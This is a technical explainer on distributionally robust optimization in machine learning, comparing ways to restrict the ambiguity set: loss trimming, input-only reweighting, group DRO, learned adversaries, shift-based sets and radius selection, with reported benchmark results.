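A model can have zero regret and still perform badly on a group. Suppose the best achievable accuracy is 90 percent for one group and 60 percent for another, because nobody recorded a feature that matters for the second. A model that reaches both figures has no regret in accuracy, so training to minimize regret would not change it. Ordinary DRO would keep adding weight to the second group, but this would mostly lower accuracy for the first. Collecting the missing feature could help the second group, as language features did for income prediction in Puerto Rico. Regret computed from the existing columns doesn't measure this possible gain, because the benchmark lacks the feature too.

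Słowik and colleagues therefore see no point in using DRO until the best achievable performance on each group is acceptable. If it isn't, they advise finding out whether the cause is too little data, an unsuitable model or something else. After robust training, they deploy the system experimentally and examine its worst errors to find groups they missed.

The constants can also prioritize a group, since a lower constant gives it more weight than its regret alone would. Słowik and Bottou point to speech recognition, where people with unfamiliar accents may stop using a system that often misunderstands them, leaving even less data from speakers like them. A lower constant for these speakers helps only if the model can still improve on their speech.

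## Can the ambiguity set be narrowed to exclude distributions no model can fit?

A modeller can exclude many distributions that no model can fit by restricting what the adversary may reweight. The modeller can make the adversary ignore the examples with the highest losses, choose weights based on inputs but not labels, or reweight whole groups rather than individual examples. Each restriction also excludes some shifts that could happen.

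Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, give two conditions for a useful ambiguity set. The set must contain the distributions the model will encounter, and some model must do well on both the target and the whole set. A large divergence ball often meets the first condition but not the second. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the same tradeoff and calls designing practical sets an open problem.

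Capping each example's weight is not enough to exclude distributions that no model can fit. CVaR over the worst tenth of the data never raises a weight more than tenfold, but it still selects examples by loss alone. In Kim and colleagues' census income results, CVaR's worst-group accuracy averaged 66.38 percent within a state, slightly above XGBoost's, but was 60.89 percent in a new state, below the ordinary network's.

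### Trimming the highest losses

If examples with flipped labels have the highest losses, the adversary can be made to ignore the highest-loss examples. *DORO*, by Zhai, Dan and colleagues, first tests whether outliers cause DRO's poor results. They trained an ordinary model on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and did this five times. On the original records, DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training even as its loss fell steadily. On the remaining 4,049, it was accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20 percent of the labels, ERM changed only slightly, but DRO became inaccurate and unstable again. The label flips are clearer evidence than the removals, because removing high-loss records also removes correctly labeled records that are hard to predict.

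Their method trims during training:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and compute their losses.
2. Drop the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, rounding the number down.
3. Compute the usual CVaR or chi-squared worst case on the rest.
4. Update the model to lower that worst-case loss.

The algorithm rounds down the number of examples it drops, so a trim of 1 percent has no effect on batches of fewer than 100 examples. A dropped example can return when its loss falls.

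In the example with ten losses, trimming one example removes the loss of 3.0 and, with a chi-squared radius of 0.5, lowers the worst-case average from 1.17 to 0.50. The example with a loss of 1.0 then gets 30 percent of the weight, as much as the hardest example had before. Trimming helps if the removed example was mislabeled and the example with a loss of 1.0 is learnable, but the algorithm cannot check either condition.

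The theory assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data are arbitrary outliers and that the rest come from a clean distribution. If the squared loss averages at most $\sigma^2$, the trimmed CVaR model's worst-case loss on clean data is within order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the lowest possible. For chi-squared, if the loss has a bounded fourth moment, this gap shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Zhai, Dan and colleagues prove that no method trained on the contaminated data can improve on these rates.

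Their guarantee for groups is weaker. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the worst group's average loss is at most

$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the trimmed objective. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is $3.0\sigma$. But the bound on squared loss alone already ensures that a tenth of the data cannot average more than $3.2\sigma$, so the theorem adds little unless outliers are much rarer.

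The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. CelebA is the hair-color task, and the CivilComments task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic.

| Dataset | ERM | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

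Trimming clearly helped on COMPAS, but the chi-squared gains in worst-group accuracy on the two larger datasets were within the margin of error. CVaR gained more on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4 to 72.2 percent. Trimming also made training steadier. With chi-squared on CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy during training fell from 8.9 to 1.6 points. Average accuracy there was still about 13 points below ERM's, so either outliers were not the main cause of that loss or trimming did not remove them.

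Trimming can also discard the minority that DRO was meant to help. In the digit experiment, typed images made up 1.67 percent of the training data, so a 2 percent trim could remove them all before the model learned to classify them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at a trim of 0.5 percent and fell with larger trims.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, note that *DORO*'s bounds require the moment condition to hold for every model in the class. Their alternative requires only the best model's loss to be regular, and it also covers small changes to the examples. However, its error bound grows with the number of input dimensions.

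### Reweighting inputs but not labels

An adversary that can use only the average loss at each input cannot single out flipped labels. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let the adversary choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, provided that only its mix of inputs differs. Write $\bar\ell(x)$ for the average loss at input $x$. The worst-case loss is then the CVaR of these averages:

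$$\min_{\eta}\ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ \bar\ell(X)-\eta\}\big]$$

Ordinary CVaR uses the individual loss $\ell$ instead of $\bar\ell(X)$. Averaging first can only lower the result, because it cancels noise that the adversary could otherwise exploit.

The coin with 80 percent ones has one input and so only one average. The adversary therefore has nothing to reweight, and the model keeps its 80 percent accuracy. If a tenth of labels are flipped evenly across all inputs, the flipped labels still make up 10 percent under every permitted reweighting, so the best achievable accuracy stays at 90 percent. It fell to 70 percent when the adversary could choose individual examples.

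The adversary can still move weight toward inputs with uncertain labels. In the earlier example, moving 0.3 of the total weight from input B, where every label is 1, to input A, where 80 percent of labels are 1, lowers the best achievable accuracy from 90 to 84 percent. It fell to 60 percent when the adversary could also select by label. As in the example with two groups and one rule, such a shift can distort what a limited model learns, but not what a flexible model learns with enough data.

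Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference between selecting single points and selecting by average loss with a regression line through the origin. In their data, 85 percent of the points lie on the right and are noisy, and 15 percent lie on the left, follow a different slope and have no noise. ERM fits the right side and has a high loss on the left. An adversary that selects single points mostly picks noisy ones on the right, so it also misses the minority on the left. An adversary that selects by average loss picks the left side, and the resulting line has similar losses on both sides.

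The average loss at an input is hard to estimate when that input occurs only once. One solution is to have several annotators label the same input. When inputs lack repeated labels, Duchi and colleagues require the weights to change smoothly with the inputs, so similar examples get similar weights. The dual problem then spreads part of a high loss to neighboring examples, with a penalty that grows with distance. A mislabeled record surrounded by well-predicted ones therefore gains less weight. If the smoothness limit is loose enough, the method becomes ordinary DRO.

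Narrowing the set this way takes a lot of data in theory. With ten input variables, the best guaranteed rate of convergence is $n^{-1/11}$ for $n$ examples, so halving the error could take 2,048 times as many examples. Duchi and colleagues found low worst-case losses even with many variables and think this rate is too pessimistic. Computation is also difficult because the dual problem has a variable for every ordered pair of examples, or about 100 million variables for 10,000 examples.

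An input-only set also leaves out changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, which caused most of the accuracy losses in WhyShift. Duchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime without knowing income or location. They propose an extension that allows such missing variables a limited effect. Restricting the set to input shifts suits photographs better than this kind of data.

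One compromise is to limit the two shifts separately. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) studies policies that choose an action for each person, such as a treatment for each patient. One radius limits how much the mix of patients can change, and another limits how much outcomes can change for a given patient and treatment. The adversary then cannot use the first radius to make outcomes unpredictable.

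### Reweighting whole groups

Hu and colleagues' remedy for their finding that DRO and ERM rank classifiers alike was to give all examples in a group the same weight. Group DRO is the most common version, and it allows any mixture of the groups:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\beta}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \beta_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g=1$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Training multiplies each $\beta_g$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model. If every group has a tenth of its labels flipped, no mixture of the groups can have more than a tenth flipped.

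Label errors concentrated in one group remain a problem. In the Waterbirds dataset, three species of land bird are labeled "waterbird". Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, corrected these labels, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6 to 94.1 percent.

Group DRO also assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA by training only on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 89.3 percent on the original split.

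Their solution is to also let the adversary move examples within each group a short distance in the network's last layer of features, without changing their labels. The limit for a group with $n_g$ examples is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has ten times the limit. At each step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that raises its loss, pulls them back if they exceed the limit, and then updates the group weights and the model.

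| Test data | Group DRO, worst group | With movement inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA, glasses shift | 59.8 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Waterbirds, species shift | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Colored digits, original | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Colored digits, rotated | 65.9 | 71.8 |

This makes the set larger but does not let the adversary pick out mislabeled examples. On the glasses shift, average accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.3 percent. But the method recovered less than half of what group DRO had lost there, and it needs a group label for every training example.

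### Learned adversaries

A modeller without group labels can train a second model to choose the weights. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) use a language model for this. It is first fitted to the training texts and their labels, which gives probabilities $q_0(x,y)$, and further training changes these to $q(x,y)$. Each example's weight is the ratio $q(x,y)/q_0(x,y)$. The language model learns to match the exponential weights of KL-DRO, but only through patterns in the text and labels. Raising the weight of one mislabeled review should therefore be harder than raising the weight of all reviews that share a phrase.

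Training two models against each other is difficult. On a small test problem, the direct version diverged, with worst-group accuracy of about 50 percent, the same as ERM's. Reversing the KL divergence in the adversary's objective, which the paper calls a crude approximation, raised that accuracy to 64.3 percent. On a set of tweets labeled for hate speech and offensive language, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2 to 69.1 percent without lowering average accuracy.

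Michel and colleagues' 2022 version drops the language model. A network $f_\psi$ scores each example from its input and label, and the weights within a batch are

$$r_i = \frac{\exp f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}$$

with a penalty on their KL divergence from equal weights. The table compares it with other adversaries, using the same classifier for each dataset. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. In the film reviews, the word "so" at the start of a sentence is a misleading clue to the label, and the tweets task is to detect abusive messages.

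| Adversary | Film reviews | Tweets | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 2.2 / 95.1 | 19.6 / 81.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 40.3 / 95.9 |
| Chi-squared | 4.7 / 95.1 | 15.7 / 81.6 | 68.5 / 89.6 | 41.8 / 95.9 |
| KL | 28.1 / 92.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 | 72.2 / 90.5 | 43.3 / 95.7 |
| Learned weights | 50.7 / 86.6 | 53.5 / 76.6 | 73.5 / 90.2 | 55.8 / 93.1 |
| Known groups | 67.7 / 77.9 | 55.2 / 72.4 | 85.6 / 89.1 | 89.2 / 92.6 |

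Learned weights gave higher worst-group accuracy than the divergence adversaries on all four datasets, though only slightly on Waterbirds. On the tweets they nearly matched group DRO, which also used group labels to choose its settings. But average accuracy fell by 8.5 points on the reviews and 5 points on the tweets.

A separate test with label noise supports the explanation that random errors are hard for learned adversaries to single out. Michel and colleagues gave each review a 0.1 probability of having its label replaced with a random one, which made about 5 percent of the labels wrong. Average accuracy fell by around 20 points under the divergence adversaries and by around 5 under the learned one. When half the labels were replaced, every method's accuracy fell to chance.

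It is less clear that the ambiguity set itself is responsible for the benefit. A large adversary network could learn nearly the same example weights as a divergence adversary, including those on mislabeled examples. Michel and colleagues suspect that updating the model and the adversary at the same time prevents this, because the adversary never finishes optimizing. In a small experiment, giving the adversary extra steps lowered worst-group accuracy, and lowered it more for larger adversaries. The benefit therefore depends partly on incomplete optimization, and the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover distributions that the adversary failed to find.

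*3D-Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to decision problems, using a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to define the set.

### Sets built from observed shifts

A modeller with data from several places or populations can measure what differs between them and let the adversary change only that. Namkoong tried this with income prediction, training on people under 25 and testing on older age groups. The adversary could change only the inputs that differed most between age groups, starting with one and adding others in turn. Accuracy in the worst age group varied a lot with the inputs chosen.

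A second case concerned public health insurance, with Nebraska as the source and Louisiana as the target. The relation between income and coverage had shifted most, so the adversary could change the label along with a few selected inputs. Results again varied a lot with which inputs were selected. Both cases show that knowing roughly where a shift occurs is not enough to choose a good ambiguity set. Both used support vector machines, so they don't show whether trees would be as sensitive to the selection.

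Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build the set from label rules estimated on source data. Each source $k$ gives an estimate $\hat P_k(y \mid x)$ of how likely each label is for a given input, and the adversary may choose any nearby mixture of these estimates:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, \hat P_k(y \mid x), \qquad \lVert \beta - \bar\beta \rVert \le \varepsilon_2$$

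The reference weights $\bar\beta$ are usually equal. The inputs come from unlabeled target data, and the adversary can move their features by up to $\varepsilon_1$. When there was only one source, the researchers drew ten random subsamples from it and fitted a rule to each.

The adversary can still make an input's label unpredictable, but only where the sources disagree about that input. If one source gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, an equal mixture gives it a probability of 0.5.

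The method did well at transferring a digit classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwriting, using ten unlabeled handwritten images per digit. A model trained only on the house numbers was 59.6 percent accurate, and STAR, an existing adaptation method, reached 66.8 percent. Adding the robust set to STAR raised accuracy to 91.3 percent, or to 85.1 percent when the radii were chosen without labeled handwritten images.

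The paper also reports a rise from 48.4 to 87.3 percent on Waterbirds, but this is harder to interpret because the target contains only waterbirds on land, so a model that called every bird a waterbird would score 100 percent. The method reached only 7.5 percent on colored digits, where every red digit had one label in the source and the other label in the target. The subsamples probably all produced rules based on color, and no mixture of such rules would contain the right one.

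### Choosing the radius

Even when the adversary is restricted, the modeller must choose a radius. One rule sets it from the smallest group the modeller wants to protect. For a group with share $\alpha$, *DORO* uses a chi-squared radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, with the divergence defined without the factor of one half. This is larger than necessary, because a ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$ already contains every subpopulation of that size. For a group that makes up a quarter of the data, the two radii are 9 and 3.

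Even the right formula for the radius can give a poor setting. The smallest group in *DORO*'s CelebA experiments made up about 0.8 percent of the data, but worst-group accuracy with trimming was highest at $\alpha = 0.25$. Setting $\alpha$ near 0.008 would have made the radius large enough to cover that group, but it would also have made the worst case much harder to fit.

Other rules estimate how much a sample could differ from its population by chance. In Nietert and colleagues' theory, the radius must exceed that difference with high probability, and the $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ rule for movement inside groups is based on the same reasoning. These rules account for limited data but not for a change of population, such as from California to Puerto Rico.

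A modeller could also split the training data in two and measure the distance between the halves. Shen and colleagues point out that this fails for KL if one half contains values missing from the other, because the divergence is then infinite. This is almost certain to happen with continuous inputs. They also give two hypothetical patient populations that both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original, although one has more high-risk patients than the other. So the radius alone doesn't determine how difficult a shift is.

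#### Validation

Validation data can be more informative, but the choice of criterion has a large effect. In their 2021 experiments on film reviews, Michel and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training:

| Stopping rule | Worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 0% |
| Best result against all saved adversaries | 25.2% |
| The same, excluding adversaries beyond a KL limit | 31.3% |
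| Highest accuracy in the worst known group | 51.0% |

The limit on KL divergence was $\log 10$, which lets an adversary put all the weight on a tenth of the data. On the abusive tweets, choosing the model by worst-group validation accuracy raised ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 19.6 to 34.1 percent without changing the training objective. The same selection method raised KL-DRO's worst-group test accuracy from 17.5 to 43.1 percent, but average accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

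Some of the gains that papers attribute to an ambiguity set may therefore come from group labels in the validation data. *DORO*'s results used such labels, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues found no satisfactory way to choose a model without them. Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that scoring validation errors against a divergence adversary would not help with that choice.

The choice matters less when accuracy is stable across settings. In the digit experiments by Kim, Jo and colleagues, a wide range of radii worked well with 100 unlabeled target images per digit, but with ten per digit, accuracy changed sharply with the limit on feature movement.

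#### The refit test as a ceiling

The refit test could provide an upper limit on the radius. The modeller would train robust models at increasing radii, refit fresh models to each worst-case distribution, and stop before the best achievable accuracy fell below that on the hardest real target. If that target's best achievable accuracy is 60 percent, the largest acceptable radius for the coin with 80 percent ones is 0.10 for KL, 0.25 for chi-squared and 0.20 for total variation.

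None of the studies discussed here has tested whether the refit test helps in choosing a radius, so its usefulness for that purpose is inferred from what it measures. A radius below the ceiling can still be too large. In the earlier three-row dataset, robust training made a logistic regression much less accurate, although a linear classifier could still fit the reweighted data well. The modeller would still need validation data to choose among the radii that pass.

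### Protection against unforeseen shifts

The main objection to narrower sets is that they give up protection against shifts nobody foresaw. If the groups are defined by hair color and gender, there is no guarantee against a change in the proportion of people who wear glasses. A set built from past differences between states may not cover the effects of a new law that changes who qualifies for insurance. Divergence balls are appealing because they cover every reweighting within the radius, including those the modeller would never have thought of.

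Covering many distributions is of little use if the ambiguity set includes one where two labels are equally likely and can't be predicted from the input. The best possible guarantee is then a log loss of 0.69. A model can achieve that on any distribution without training data by giving each label a probability of one half.

The objection has more force at smaller radii. For the coin with a total-variation radius of 0.1, the robust forecast of 0.70 keeps the full 80 percent accuracy, and its worst-case loss of 0.61 is lower than that of a 50-50 forecast. This guarantee covers every reweighting within that radius, foreseen or not. A modeller can therefore allow large changes in known groups and only small changes of other kinds. Jo and colleagues do something similar by letting group shares vary freely while limiting movement inside each group.
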